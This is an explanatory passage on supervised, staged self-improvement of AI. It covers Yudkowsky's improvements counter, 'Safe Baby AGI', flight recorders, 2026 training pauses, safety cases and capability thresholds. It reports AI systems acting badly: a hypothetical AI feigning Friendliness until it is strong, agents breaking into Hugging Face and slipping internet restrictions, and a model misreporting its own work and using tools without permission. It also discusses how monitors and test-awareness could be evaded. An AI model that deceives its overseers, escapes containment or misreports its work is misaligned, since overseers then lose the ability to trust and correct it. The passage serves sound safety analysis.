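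The AI wants to improve itself only because it expects this to make it more Friendly. If it also knows that it makes mistakes, it can see that too much improvement without outside guidance might make it less Friendly. Suppose a batch of changes is worth 1 if the AI's goals survive, and −1,000 if the changes damage the goals and no one repairs them. With programmers watching, the chance of unrepaired damage might be 1 in 10,000, so the batch has an expected value of about 0.9. If no one is watching, the chance might be 1 in 100, which lowers the expected value to about −9. The AI then does better to wait for the programmers, since it loses little by the delay.

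In Yudkowsky's illustration, a further step of growth is normally worth +1,000, but this falls to −100 once the unreviewed total passes 50,000 and to −10,000 once it passes 51,000. Only further steps lose their value, because if past improvements did too, the AI might undo everything it had learned.

An AI that understood this reason could catch some of what the counter misses. It could recognise that a single change to how it invented heuristics had taken it well beyond what the programmers had seen, and call them even though the counter was only at 1. It could also tell them about improvements building up in parts of the system the counter did not monitor.

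The calculation still depends on the AI's estimate of its own fallibility. In the example, the AI carries on alone if it puts the chance of unrepaired damage below about 1 in 1,000, so an overconfident AI would carry on alone too early. This is a good reason to keep the fixed limits as well, at least for an AI of intermediate ability. Yudkowsky thought a mature AI that discovered the hidden emergency code could accept even that, if it agreed that its earlier self had been fallible enough to need a backup.

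Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to believe that its predictions of the programmers' guidance were too uncertain to replace the guidance itself. That belief would become false if the AI came to understand people well enough, and deference based on uncertain goals has the same limit. He accepted that no AI could justify waiting forever. He thought an AI that could work out the need for a controlled ascent by itself could usually manage a fast rise without one. The safeguard is for the earlier stage, when the AI can accept the programmers' reason for a controlled ascent but could not have discovered it.

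### Upbringing or proof

Bieger, Thórisson and Wang (2015), in *Safe Baby AGI*, rely on upbringing much more heavily. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and Pei Wang is the researcher who argued that goals drift away from their origins. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A general AI has to adapt to situations that its designers did not foresee.
2. What it does will therefore depend on its experience as well as its design.
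3. Nobody can predict its behaviour far ahead from its code, so no proof can guarantee that it will be safe.
4. It will start with little knowledge and few resources, and its makers will control what it learns.
5. Their best hope of making it safe is to educate it properly.

The AI's education would emphasise peaceful ways of reaching goals, the risks of aggression and the value of relationships. Its makers would not train it in harmful skills such as warfare, and would let it develop only as far as they were comfortable with. They would study its behaviour at each point and use what they learned to improve the design.

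The third step is too strong, because a proof can rule out one kind of action without predicting what the system will do, as it can for the program that factors numbers. The argument works better against a proof that the AI will behave well in general, because nobody can yet state what behaving well means in every situation an adaptive system might face.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, describes a project by the AI researcher Bas Steunebrink called experience-based AI. Such a system slowly phases in changes as experience supports them and drops those that experience contradicts. In addition to using a proof, researchers would teach and test the AI in complicated environments that challenge its goals.

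*Safe Baby AGI* offers no experimental evidence for education. Thórisson's group had developed AERA, a system that grew from a small hand-written seed, but the paper does not draw on it. Bieger and colleagues write that until general AI systems exist to study, any proposal about their safety rests on "weak conjecture". That applies to their own proposal as much as to the proofs they criticise.

Yudkowsky also relied on teaching, but only for an AI whose goal structure would make it take the lessons as intended.

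### Whether good behaviour lasts

Supervising an AI while it is weak is useful only if its behaviour then helps predict its behaviour when it is strong. It might not. Yudkowsky expected that a socially intelligent AI whose goals had gone wrong would probably pretend to be Friendly until it became superintelligent.

Bieger and colleagues reply that an AI at the level of a baby could not hide its intelligence or charm its keepers. They think people could easily detect that it was radically improving itself, acquiring resources or learning dangerous skills. Even in the most extreme forecasts, they add, an AI doesn't go from fairly harmless to a threat to humanity in a single step, so people would have a chance to intervene. A hostile AI would also have reason to be cautious, since a failed takeover could lead to its destruction and a stronger AI might be waiting for it to try.

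This is a good reply for the earliest stage. But an AI might learn to hide its intentions long before it could overpower anyone, and people could no longer rely on the warning signs after that. They would have to stop its growth before then, but their tests would not detect successful concealment. The AI's reasons for caution might only make it wait longer before acting.

Yudkowsky's remedy was a "flight recorder", a tamper-proof log of every input to the AI from its first moments. Programmers could use it to reconstruct the AI's exact state at any time and search for the moment when it decided to hide something. He expected this to be very expensive. In a cheaper version, the AI, while still Friendly, would help build a subsystem that wrote a readable summary of the AI's thoughts to storage the AI couldn't alter. The summary would expose a plan to deceive only if the plan appeared in it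 before the AI could disguise it.

An AI's behaviour can also change without any deceit. Hibbard's machine would sincerely please its programmers as long as that was its only way to get smiles, so a complete record of its thoughts would contain no plan to hide anything. Wisdom tournaments address this problem more directly because the AI is asked how it would act under different conditions, but its answer is still a prediction about itself. Keeping the gains in ability small between reviews also helps, because each new version then goes only a little beyond what people have tested, and they may notice a change in its behaviour while they can still reverse it.

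### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026, AI companies began pausing training while their safeguards caught up. This resembles a controlled ascent, although the systems were not seed AIs and people made the decision to pause.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a pause that OpenAI announced in August. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tried smaller ones. It paused because its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July, and because it had early evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the level of hacking ability its safety framework calls Critical. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, tested them with simulated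 attacks and expanded its monitoring.

A second pause followed in September. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

In a separate case, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also worse about pushing ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. So good behaviour in one version did not guarantee it in the next, even within one family of models. OpenAI found the change in testing before release, which is what staged reviews are meant to achieve.

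Anthropic also delayed the start of training for new advanced models by six weeks. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report drawing on the technology news site TechCrunch, says Anthropic described the decision as unrelated to any safety incidents.

The company itself made the decision in every case. The September pause was a response to a problem that had already occurred, whereas the improvements counter is supposed to respond to growth alone. The August pause was partly a response to growth, because OpenAI was also reacting to signs of what Astra might become able to do.

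OpenAI's new monitoring system examines model activity continuously, according to Help Net Security, and the company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. People could therefore take an hour to respond, and Yudkowsky had rejected hourly checks of his counter because "a lot can happen in an hour." The delay is probably less serious in present-day training, where a model does not redesign itself every few seconds, but an agent attacking another computer system could do considerable damage in that time.

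### Safety cases before further training

A safety case requires the developer to argue beforehand that going ahead is safe, whereas a pause after an incident depends on people noticing that something is wrong. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training as part of development.

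In late September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would meet the standard of a full safety case. The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure:

- The training team argues that its methods for training good behaviour, containing the model and monitoring it are adequate.
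- Another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.
- During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

The automatic pause most resembles Yudkowsky's counter, because it makes a lack of human attention a reason to stop. The guidelines also include a partial flight recorder. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company recommends storing transcripts of its agents' actions where no one can later edit them. It also recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade people who monitor that reasoning. Developers should track whether models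 recognise when they are being tested, which is a measurable form of the old worry that an AI may behave well only while it is weak.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability. A safety case for the next stage of a seed AI would have the same weakness, since most of its evidence would come from the present stage.

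By November, OpenAI had begun to apply the idea. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before employees can use a research model, and another before the public can. During training, when the model's alignment is least certain, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, and its research systems have no live internet access. To find weak points in the system, teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of it. As a model gains wider access, the company relies more on the model's own good behaviour. Yudkowsky expected a similar shift, from code that stops a young AI to reasons that a mature one accepts.

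Outside evaluators check part of this work. In mid-November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to assess its models during training and internal use. Apollo will examine, among other things, whether training has rewarded models for working against their developers and whether monitors would detect this. It will publish its findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

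In a September post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement is not happening and that no one should pursue it until it can be done safely.

The most recent proposal comes closest to growing a system in supervised stages. At the start of December, InfoCom reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want shared standards to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before a model passed each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. The proposed criteria for the first threshold focus on whether people can still monitor the model, which OpenAI has found harder as ability increases. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its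 abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

OpenAI favours setting the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much better at solving problems while its perplexity stayed the same. Perplexity figures are also hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.
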